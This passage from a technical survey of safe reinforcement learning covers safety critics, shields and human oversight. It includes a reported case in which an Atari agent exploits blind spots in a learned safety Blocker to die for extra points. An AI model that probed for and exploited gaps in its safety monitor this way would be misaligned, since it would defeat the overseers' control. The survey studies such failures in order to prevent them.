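*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used this update in a method called SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), and the update also appears in later safety critics. The agent first trains its critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to filter its actions. At each step, the agent samples several actions from the policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the threshold and picks one of the rest. If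 none is left, it takes the least risky of the sampled actions. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates as safe.

During practice, the program prefers actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, so that the critic gets data near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The threshold was 0.1 and the discount 0.7, or 0.65 in the first of three simulated tasks:

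- An agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. With SQRL, it fell in about 1% of cases while learning the final task.
- A four-legged Minitaur robot practised walking at 0.3 metres a second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while the same algorithm without a safety critic fell roughly three times as often.
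- A five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it an eighth further. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method in the comparison, but the algorithm without a critic learned the task better.

Srinivasan and colleagues report cumulative failures only as curves, which show substantially fewer failures for SQRL than for earlier safe learning methods. The curves exclude failures during practice, which lasted between 50,000 and a million steps.

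With these settings, the critic could warn of an inevitable failure at most six steps ahead, or five in the lava task. SQRL's success therefore suggests that the agents could still avoid failure a few steps beforehand. It provides little evidence about failures that become unavoidable much earlier.

The paper also proves that the discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold, assuming a perfect critic, practice data that cover everything the agent later meets, and a safe action in every state that isn't already a failure. The last assumption rules out sequences of states that lead unavoidably to failure, because the final state before failure has no safe action. Limiting the discounted probability also doesn't limit the real one, since an agent that is certain to fail in ten steps has a discounted probability of 0.03.

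Old crashes can make a critic too pessimistic about a newer policy, so Srinivasan and colleagues train their critic on a small buffer of recent episodes in which the shield was active. But they sample the action a′ in the target from the policy without its shield, because early in training the critic rated most actions as likely to fail, and the shield would have rejected nearly all the safe ones.

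In the lava task, changing the threshold changed the agent's route as intended. The agent took the detour at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed between the pits at 0.2.

### Without a discount, everything can be unsafe

From here until the section returns to critics for a fixed policy, an unsafe state is one from which failure is unavoidable. This is a yes-or-no property, so a discount that turns 1 into 0.03 seems out of place. Castellano and colleagues examined what happens without one. They assume a deterministic world with a finite number of actions, and let b(s, a) be 1 if failure is unavoidable after action a and 0 if the agent can still avoid it for ever. This function satisfies

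b(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · min b(s′, a′)

where the minimum is over the next actions a′, because the agent is free to choose the safest one.

The trouble is that other functions satisfy the equation too. One of them calls everything unsafe, with b = 1 for every state and action. To check it, put 1 on both sides:

- If s is a failure state, the right side is 1 + 0 · 1 = 1.
- If s is any other state, the right side is 0 + 1 · 1 = 1.

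If a network labels every state unsafe, both sides of the equation are equal in every state, so training has no error to correct. Labeling every state safe does not satisfy the equation, because the right side is 1 in a failure state.

A discount removes the false solution. With γ = 0.99, the right side for an ordinary state becomes 0.99 instead of 1, so the two sides no longer match. The discounted update is a *contraction*, which means it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. For a robot standing still in a safe posture, the undiscounted equation is b = b, which any value satisfies, while the discounted equation is Q = γQ, which only Q = 0 satisfies.

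Castellano and colleagues prove that each remaining solution marks out a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, and which it cannot enter from outside. Suppose a robot is on one of two islands separated by deadly water. The equation then has four solutions: both islands are safe, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Only the solution that marks both islands as safe is fully correct, but all four mark the water as unsafe. An exact solution can therefore mark safe states as unsafe, but it never misses an unsafe state.

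A one-way bridge from the first island to the second rules out the solution in which only the second is safe. If the second island is safe, the equation requires the first to be safe too, because a robot on the first island could walk across to the second.

This also explains how known-safe data can steer the training. A single state with a fixed "safe" label rules out the all-unsafe solution. It also forces a "safe" label on every state from which the agent can reach it without failing. The training program therefore keeps a fixed set of known-safe examples in the data throughout, and adds the recorded steps that the right side of the equation labels unsafe. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will reach a good solution, because the network can satisfy the equation on the recorded steps and still mislabel states between them. Castellano and colleagues report only that the safe examples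 helped prevent the collapse in practice.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The agent could choose among five torques, and the known-safe examples were a small grid of states near upright. The competing critic learned from the pendulum's angular distance to the horizontal, with a discount of 0.9999. Over five runs, the binary critic led to significantly fewer failures during training. After training, an agent choosing at random among the actions the binary critic rated safe never or almost never failed. The distance-based critic matched this only at cautious thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

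The pendulum experiment is more a first check of the theory than evidence about robots, because a pendulum has only two state variables and every episode started from a state known to be safe. The method would also need changes to work in noisy environments. It treats an action as unsafe if even the best policy afterwards leaves any chance of failure, and on a slippery floor that could be true of every action.

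### Learning a distance to failure

The competing critic in the pendulum example belongs to a family based on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which a system can avoid a forbidden region. These critics replace the failure signal with a margin m(s), which is positive in permitted states and negative in failure states. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the edge of the road. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the car will have from state s onward if it does its best to stay safe. A car driving towards a wall at 100 miles an hour from one metre away has a positive margin but a negative safety value.

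The usual update is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · m(s) + γ · min{m(s), max V(s′)}

where the maximum is over the actions that lead to the next state s′. The minimum keeps the worst margin so far, and the discount again makes the solution unique.

A safety margin, which measures how close the agent is to failure, lets it learn from near misses. If a car passes a wall at 20 centimetres, a binary signal only marks the step as safe, while a margin also shows the critic how close the car came to crashing. The agent can then begin to tell safer from riskier states before the first crash. But someone has to supply the margin. A range sensor can measure the distance to a wall, and a formula based on body height and tilt may do for a walking robot. If failure means that a passenger calls the drive reckless, there is no obvious formula for how close the drive came to it.

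The discount can also give an unsafe state a positive safety value. Suppose a car can no longer stop in time, and its margin falls from 10 to 1 in steps of 1, then to −1 in the crash. Ten steps before the crash, a discount of 0.99 gives a safety value of −0.37, which is correctly negative. A discount of 0.9 gives +3.8, because the large early margins outweigh the crash. Training programs therefore often raise the discount gradually towards 1.

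El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) remove this error in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* by multiplying the whole margin m at t steps ahead by γᵗ. Because γᵗ is positive, the margin keeps its sign. In the example with a discount of 0.9, the crash contributes −0.35, so the value stays negative. They prove that their update is still a contraction, and in numerical tests its boundary between safe and unsafe states closely matched the exact one.

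A network that has to learn these values still faces the difficulty. Over an unlimited horizon, the discounted margins of a car that stays safe for ever shrink towards 0, and so does its value. With the same discount, a crash 100 steps ahead has a value of about −0.00003. The sign is right, but a tiny error in the network would reverse it.

Most of these critics estimate safety alone, and a separate policy performs the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn one value for both. Roughly, their update takes the lower of the current policy's expected reward and its safety value, so the agent gains nothing from extra reward once the safety value is lower. The designer has to scale the safety margin to match the rewards because the update compares the two directly. The convergence proof covers finite tables of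 states and actions. With neural networks, they report almost no violations on several control tasks, even under adversarial disturbances, but they measured violations after training, not during it.

### Comparing the learning rules with known answers

Researchers rarely know which states of a complex robot are unsafe, so they usually judge a critic by how often the agent fails. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) compared learning rules on two small problems with exact solutions. In one, a particle with limited acceleration must stay between two points on a line. In the other, a simple car moving at constant speed must steer into a circle, and a state is "unsafe" if the car can't reach the circle from it.

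Every rule trained on the same kind of data, collected by a random policy, and used the known best safety controller to choose the next action in its target. The critic was scored by the probability that it ranks a random unsafe state as riskier than a random safe one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The signed-distance rule scored close to 1 on both problems, with little variation over five runs. SQRL's rule did reasonably well with the particle but not with the car. A conservative variant, designed to overestimate risk, did consistently worse than SQRL's rule. SQRL's rule worked better with a discount of 0.9 than with the original 0.7. Its accuracy in yes-or-no decisions depended heavily on the threshold.

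Bingqing Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because the signed-distance rule received a distance measurement at every step and the other rules received only a failure signal. The experiment shows how much a distance measure helps when one is available, but not whether the minimum in the update would help without it. The known safety controller also removed a large part of the problem, since an agent on a real task has to learn when it is in danger and how to escape at the same time.

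They then used the signed-distance rule in a racing simulator, where the critic estimated safety from camera images and speed. An ordinary learning agent initially completed about 5% of a 3.8-kilometre lap. An agent with a fixed safety critic, calculated from a simplified model of the car, initially completed almost 80%, but at less than 10 kilometres an hour. As this agent learned to drive faster, its completion rate fell, because full braking near the limit made the car spin. The agent with the learned critic did far better early on than the ordinary agent, even though its critic started from random weights. It also recovered from risky positions more smoothly than the agent with the fixed critic.

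### Looking further before bootstrapping

The signal also spreads backward slowly in distance-based critics. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by looking further along the recording before using the critic's estimate. For each training example, the program draws a random number of steps, n, finds the worst margin over those n steps, and usually combines it with the critic's estimate for the state that follows. The longer the look ahead, the less often it uses that estimate. With the paper's main setting, n averages about 100, so one update can carry a warning back across the whole fall.

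They tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid with a fixed walking policy, so an unsafe state here is one from which that policy later fails. In simulation, random disturbances pushed the robot towards failure. The researchers also pushed the real robot or threw balls at it, and used critics trained in simulation. The table gives the share of dangers that each critic missed, which the paper calls the false positive rate. The last column is for a critic trained directly on the worst margin in the rest of each recording, without bootstrapping.

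| Test | One step | Many steps | Rest of the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Avoiding balls, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Avoiding balls, real | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

In simulation, the one-step critic gave only about 22% of the longest possible warning before a failure, while the multi-step critic gave at least 98%. A critic that looked two steps ahead on average still missed between 32% and 48% of unsafe states.

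The gap is too large to be an accident, but the experiment favoured the multi-step critic. Training lasted only 2,000 updates, and the one-step critic has to pass the signal back one step at a time. The table also leaves out false alarms, so a critic that called every state unsafe would score 0%. However, the multi-step critic's margins were much more accurate on the two simulated walking tasks, so it can't simply have been calling more states unsafe.

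The multi-step critic missed far more failures on the real robot than in simulation. On flat ground, the two-step version did slightly better, missing 18.8%. Rui Chen and colleagues suspect that looking many steps ahead relies on predictable motion, and that noisy sensors and real pushes make the motion harder to predict.

The critic without bootstrapping had the lowest miss rate in every simulated test. When recordings are complete and the policy doesn't change, there seems to be little reason to bootstrap. Rui Chen and colleagues defend bootstrapping for cases where the program has only fragments of episodes or must learn while the robot is operating. During online learning, long recordings also go out of date as the policy changes, which could not be tested in this experiment because the policy was fixed.

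### The probability that disappears when an episode ends

A failure can also distort what the agent learns about its task. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* trains robots without a reward to reach goals. Its critic learns to distinguish states the robot reached after a given action from states in other recordings. For each example, the program draws a future step at random, with nearer steps more likely, and treats the robot's position at that step as a goal the action led to. The higher the critic scores an action for a goal, the more the policy favours that action when given that goal.

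If the robot falls, the program can draw positions only from the steps before the fall. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the program overrate actions that lead to a fall. Suppose one robot rushes to its goal, stands there from step 6 to step 10, and falls. Another walks carefully, arrives at step 71 and stays until step 500. With a discount of 0.99, step h should have a weight of 0.01 · 0.99^(h−1). The total weight of the time at the goal is then 0.047 for the first robot and 0.49 for the second, about ten times as much.

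But the program rescales the weights of the remaining steps so that they add up to 1. If L steps remain before the fall, their original total is

Z = 1 − γᴸ

which is 0.096 for the first robot and 0.993 for the second. Dividing by these totals gives about 0.49 for both, so the critic has no reason to prefer the robot that stays on its feet. Li and colleagues call Z the *survival mass*. Early in training, when most recordings end in a quick fall, the agent may keep reinforcing the behaviour that made it fall.

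Safe-CRL makes two corrections. It multiplies each example's training loss by the Z of its recording, so that short recordings don't influence the critic too much. It also adds the logarithm of the expected Z to the critic's score when it updates the policy. This subtracts about 2.35 from the score of an action that leads to a fall after ten more steps, and almost nothing from the score of one after which the robot survives for 500.

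Safe-CRL trains a small extra network to estimate Z for a new state and action. For each example, the program draws a random number of steps and labels the example 1 if the robot survived for longer than that and 0 if it didn't. The network is therefore a safety classifier whose label horizon varies between examples. Over many draws, it learns the probability of surviving past a random cut-off. One minus this probability is what SQRL's critic estimates, apart from a single factor of γ, but Safe-CRL estimates it without bootstrapping.

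Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the same method without the corrections on twelve simulated tasks, in which falling or entering a forbidden area ended the episode. They made the walking tasks harder with slippery ground and, for the humanoid, weaker motors. Both the average survival time and the average time at the goal rose in all twelve. These are three of the tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps:

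| Task | Steps at the goal, before and after | Steps survived, before and after | Episodes reaching the goal, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, large area with pitfalls | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

In five tasks, all with the four-legged robot, fewer episodes reached the goal, so some of the extra safety came from caution. The humanoid on open ground still survived for well under half of the episode on average. The comparison didn't include any method designed to limit safety violations, and the results don't show how often the robots fell during training.

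Nearly all the improvement came from the logarithm. In a smaller version of the open-ground humanoid test, the humanoid spent 14 steps at the goal without corrections, 28 with the weighted loss alone, 289 with the logarithm alone and 297 with both.

Li and colleagues also tried learning the survival mass by bootstrapping. The results were competitive on the tasks they selected for the four-legged robot, but much worse for the humanoid on open ground and for a simulated car. Direct sampling can overestimate survival, because a robot still standing at the time limit counts as a survivor.

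## Dangers the classifier misses, and why the agent runs into them

An unsafe action here is one that is likely to lead to failure. A classifier that misses few unsafe actions on average can still miss most of the ones a robot takes, because training favours actions that earn more reward, and an unsafe shortcut often earns more than the safe route.

### How reward picks out the errors

Suppose 20 different unsafe actions would each earn more than the best safe one, and the shield has an independent 2% chance of missing each of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 100 such actions, it is about 87%.

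Suppose the shield blocks 19 of 20 unsafe actions. Once the agent has tried the one the shield misses and received the reward, the next updates make that action more likely. The shield would still block the other 19, but the agent has stopped proposing them. The miss rate is still 5% over all 20 unsafe actions, but it is 100% over the ones the agent now proposes.

Classifiers tend to give similar actions similar outputs, so they miss dangerous actions in clusters. This makes it less likely that they miss any at all, but when they miss one, they usually miss several related ones too. A classifier that keeps learning can correct a missed danger after the robot fails, but this takes at least one failure, and the agent may then find another danger the classifier misses.

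The same thing happens without a threshold if the agent simply prefers actions with a low estimated risk. Say ten actions all have a true risk of 30%, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 15% on average, but the action it belongs to is no safer than the others. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write this as

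E[min(Q(s′, a′) + error)] ≤ min Q(s′, a′)

where Q is the true expected cost, both minimums are over the next actions a′, and the errors average zero. Bootstrapping then passes the low estimate back to earlier states.

To check for this bias, they tested the critics in two established constraint methods, which estimate the total cost of future safety violations. They compared these estimates with the true values, calculated as the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently underestimated the cost during training in several environments. The measurement doesn't isolate the cause, because a critic that starts near zero and learns slowly would also give estimates that are too low.

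An agent whose critic underestimates costs can break a limit while appearing to keep it. In the *SafeExplorer* experiments, the constraint method CPO settled at 0.96 falls per episode on the Go1 quadruped, about 19 times its limit of 0.05. It kept its limit on a simpler runner that rarely fell. *SafeExplorer* attributes the difference to CPO penalising falls only after they happen, so the result is at most indirect evidence of biased cost estimates.

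### Why a good test score is not enough

Testing the classifier on stored data doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose it mislabels 100 of 100,000 stored states, an error rate of 0.1%, and those 100 are the only stored states from a narrow passage that the agent has rarely used. If the agent then learns to use the passage as a shortcut and spends 20% of its time there, the error rate on the states it visits rises to 20%, although the classifier hasn't changed.

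The general rule is

error on new states ≤ C · error on stored states

where C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the new policy visits a state and how often the state occurs in the stored data. In the example, C is 200. If the new policy reaches a state that the data don't contain, C is infinite and there is no bound at all.

Small policy updates keep C low between consecutive updates, but the ratios multiply over many updates. If visits to the passage grow by 10% with each update, they are more than 13,000 times as frequent after 100 updates. The classifier therefore has to keep training on new data from the places the agent is moving towards.

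### A human overseer and an imitator

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn without a single catastrophe if a person watched it at first. The person saw every frame of a slowed-down Atari game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A safe action replaced the blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, the Blocker, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

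Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They chose catastrophes that a player can still avoid at the last moment, so they only had to recognise immediate danger:

- In Pong, the paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the normal game.
- In Space Invaders, the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, the player loses a life on the first level, usually by touching the Coyote that chases it.

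Missed dangers were the main concern, so the threshold was chosen to avoid them, even though this meant accepting false alarms. The threshold starts very low, which blocks many harmless actions, and is raised until the agent can learn the game.

Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it hadn't trained on, including one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

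In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that still means about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying for points, and the death rate stayed low for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the Blocker failed because this position looks different from the others. They describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs that the classifier misjudges.

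The overseers then went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few labelling mistakes had evidently caused most of the deaths, and the overseers looked for them only after the agent had exploited the Blocker's resulting errors.

### The agent without a Blocker

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but were no longer blocked after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate never seemed to approach zero in any of the three games.

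To find out why, they counted how often the agent with a Blocker *attempted* a catastrophe in Pong after it had mastered the game. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Learning continued | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by their probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable one | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts continued even when the agent always took its most probable action, so random choices were not the only cause. They stopped only when learning was also switched off, which points to the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. The probability that the trained agent's network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. A Blocker prevents the consequences of this forgetting if it stays in place permanently and its own weights are fixed.

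### How much human time this takes

The time a person must spend is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. (This C has nothing to do with the ratio above.) In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The figure was this low because the untrained agent constantly attempted catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year, because an agent may need 100 million frames just to reach all the places where it could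 fall.

One proposal is to use agents that explore aggressively at first, so that the person supervising them sees many attempted catastrophes early. This works only if the person can block every attempt, which rules out tasks that move too fast for a human to react.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Since reward draws the agent towards underestimated risks, a common remedy is to make the estimates too high. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this with an extra term in the training loss. The program trains the safety critic Q(s, a) to minimise

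−α · E[Q(s, a_π)] + α · E[Q(s, a)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

where s and a come from the replay buffer, a_π is an action that the current policy would take in s, and y is the usual bootstrapped target.

- The first term rewards high risk estimates for the actions the policy would take now.
- The second term rewards low estimates for the actions in the buffer. Without it, every estimate would rise.
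- The third term keeps the estimates close to their targets.

The weight α sets the strength of the first two. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, setting the slope of the loss to zero would give

Q(s, a) = y + α · (π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and β is the action's share of the recorded actions in that state. Let α be 0.5, as in the experiments. If an action makes up 20% of the records and the policy now takes it 30% of the time, its estimate rises by 0.25. If the policy takes it only 10% of the time, its estimate falls by 0.25.

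The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the actions the policy takes, but not for every action. It raises the estimate most for actions the policy now takes much more often than they appear in the data. An agent exploiting a missed danger would be taking actions of this kind. In a neural network the effect is harder to predict, because the estimates for different actions share weights. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α and found almost no difference in performance, which one would not expect from the formula for a table.

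As in SQRL, a Lagrange multiplier limits the estimated risk during policy updates, and a filter rejects risky actions while the robot is operating. The filter's threshold is

(1 − γ) · (χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and γ is the discount. With a discount of 0.99, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. If the recent rate is above the limit, the threshold is negative and no probability can pass. The program samples up to 100 actions, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Picking the lowest of 100 noisy estimates brings back some of the bias that the conservative training is supposed to remove.

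### What the bound on failures requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · M/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action adds to the risk. δ is the limit on how far one update can change the policy. M is the largest value, across all states, of the average change in risk from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step.

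Overestimation lowers the bound and large policy changes raise it. But with the published settings, a δ of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 times M. Even an M of 0.001 would add 1.4 to the bound, though the probability being bounded can't exceed 1.

A guarantee that the failure rate stays below χ has to cover the worst case, in which M is 2. The overestimation Δ then has to be greater than 28. Since the critic's estimates can't exceed 1, Δ can't exceed 2, so no critic could satisfy the condition with these settings. The theorem supports combining cautious estimates with small policy updates, but it doesn't give a usable number for the experiments.

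The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes has passed the filter. The limit of 100 samples breaks this assumption, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. A further theorem limits the total number of failures to growing with the square root of the number of training steps, provided that the permitted failure rate shrinks over time, so four times as much training would only double the limit. This limit also grows with the number of possible states, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

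### Results of the conservative critic

The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a Laikago quadruped had to walk without falling. The only safety signal was whether the agent had failed.

The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the agents earned similar or higher rewards. CPO and a method that used 20 ordinary critics also eventually came close to zero failures, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. Each result comes from four runs. The quadruped started with a policy that could already stand.

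Even when the permitted failure rate was zero, the agents failed quite a few times at the start. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes. Learning with a cautious loss still requires some failures.

### Trusting the most pessimistic critic

The method with 20 critics uses an ensemble, which is another type of remedy. Ensemble methods train several critics from different random starting weights and use the highest risk estimate, or an average of the highest ones. The quadruped critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, for example, uses the more pessimistic estimates in its ensemble. If errors are random, one critic's underestimate doesn't matter as long as another critic's risk estimate is high enough.

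If each of four critics misses 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, all four will miss about one danger in 10,000. But if 4% of dangers are of a kind absent from the training data, all four will probably miss those, which would make the ensemble's miss rate at least 4%, or 400 times as high.

Critics in an ensemble are usually similar. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they share a network design and training experience and differ only in their starting weights. That method uses the disagreement between critics to explore where the cost might be low, rather than to be more cautious. Different starting weights help in states unlike anything in the data, because each network extrapolates differently and at least one often predicts a high cost. They don't help when a danger looks like something safe. If a robot has often walked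 on shiny tiles but never on ice, every critic learns that shiny floors are safe. A wrong label also misleads every critic, so an ensemble trained on the faulty Road Runner frames might have had the same gap.

Training each critic on a different part of the data makes their errors less alike, but there are only thirty recorded falls, and each critic would learn from fewer of them.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested what taking the maximum of four cost estimates adds. Their agents' weights are fixed after training, so the agents adapt only by using a record of recent episodes as input. A shield compares the maximum with the agent's remaining safety budget. On tasks unlike the training tasks, they checked whether each estimate was at least as high as the cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate for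 what follows. If it was lower, the critic had underestimated the cost, judging by its own next estimate. The table gives the share of steps that passed this check.

| Task | Average of four critics | Highest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room with obstacles | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah runner | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Four-legged Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% |

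Taking the maximum improved the result of the check in three tasks and made it slightly worse in two. It can worsen the result because it raises the estimate for the following state as well as the current one, and the check measures whether the estimates are consistent with each other, not how far they are from the true cost. Despite the mixed results in this table, the agent with the complete shield had an equal or lower average cost than the same kind of agent without a shield in all five tasks, and it earned more reward in four.

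Another of their tests is consistent with the calculation for 20 unsafe actions. One version of the shield removes every sampled action whose estimated cost is over the budget and chooses among the rest. When they increased the number of sampled actions from 4 to 32, both the reward and the cost rose for HalfCheetah and Ant. A larger sample includes more good actions, but it also creates more chances for the shield to let a bad one through.

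### Adding caution only where it is needed

Raising every estimate by the same amount can leave the agent too cautious to learn, so several recent methods vary the amount. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) raises the critic's estimates more where they are uncertain, and reports about 40% fewer safety violations with similar or higher rewards. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) combines a conservative critic that predicts a distribution of costs with a limit on how costly exploration may become. This method kept costs under control during data collection in running, navigation and driving tasks.

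In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the extra caution comes from a learned model of the environment. The cost of each step becomes

c(s, a) + λ · σ(s, a)

where σ is the model's uncertainty and λ is a weight. The paper proves that with a suitable λ, adding up these costs gives an upper bound on the true expected cost. The critic evaluates a cautious policy that exists before training, and the agent switches to this policy early enough to stay within its limit. As the agent collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and it can explore further. The method depends on having such a policy, and on σ being large wherever the model is wrong.

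Gao and colleagues raise the estimate near recorded violations. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. Before a final scaling, the extra cost is the square root of a sum over the ten nearest stored states, in which a state at distance l contributes

0.001 / (l² + 0.001)

An exact match contributes 1, while a state at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09. The program also compares its estimates with the costs of recent episodes and increases the extra cost if the estimates are too low.

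In eight simulated navigation and running tasks, with six runs each, MICE reduced violations and earned rewards similar to or higher than those of most of the alternatives. Its critic's average error moved close to zero. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant, the agents earned less reward. They also broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so a larger safety margin did not reliably make them safer.

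MICE can add caution only near violations already in its memory, which it fills with unsafe states from the previous policy. In Road Runner, it would have added none for the top corner of the screen until the agent had died there, and it could then have lost that record once the agent stayed away.

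## False alarms, and features that separate safe from unsafe states

If a classifier misses a danger, the robot eventually falls, which provides an example for correcting the error. But after a false alarm, the shield blocks the action and the robot does something else, so the training data never includes the outcome of the blocked action. In this section, an unsafe state or action is one from which failure is likely under the current policy, unless otherwise noted.

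### How one fall can close a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal through a short corridor or by a long detour. Each pass through the corridor carries a 2% risk of a fall, well below the shield's limit of 10%. The classifier estimates the risk as the share of past passes that ended in a fall. The robot completes two passes safely but falls on the third, so the estimate jumps to 33% and the shield closes the corridor. The robot now always takes the detour. With no further passes through the corridor, the estimate stays at 33%, even if the robot's gait later improves so much that it would never fall there again.

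Any fall within the first nine passes pushes the estimate above 10%, and the chance of such a fall is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If many robots learned separately, about one in six would stop using the corridor for this reason, and the average estimate of its risk across all the robots would settle at about 7% instead of 2%.

The opposite error, underestimating the risk, doesn't last. If the true risk of falling were 30% and the robot got through its first few passes unharmed, the shield would allow it to use the corridor. The robot would then keep using the corridor until it had fallen often enough to push the estimate over the limit.

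Psychologists call this pattern the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offered it as an alternative explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. An agent that learns from a penalty instead of a shield likewise still enters the corridor occasionally, so its estimate can recover, but if it enters a hundredth as often, recovery takes a hundred times as long.

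Researchers also can't count a shield's false alarms from its own records, because those records contain outcomes only for the actions it allowed.

A neural network gives similar states similar outputs, so after one fall on wet tiles the robot may avoid every tiled corridor in the building. But safe passes through one corridor can also lower the estimated risk of another that the robot no longer enters. Whether a false alarm lasts therefore depends partly on which places the network treats as similar.

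### Apple tasting

Learning theorists study one-sided feedback under the name *apple tasting*. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the name comes from a toy problem in which a learner at a packaging plant looks at apples one by one, decides which to taste, and finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. In the formal version given in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a shield, 1 would mean "safe, go ahead".

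*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if a program can learn a class of rules in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every label, then a program that makes no random choices can also learn that class from one-sided feedback.

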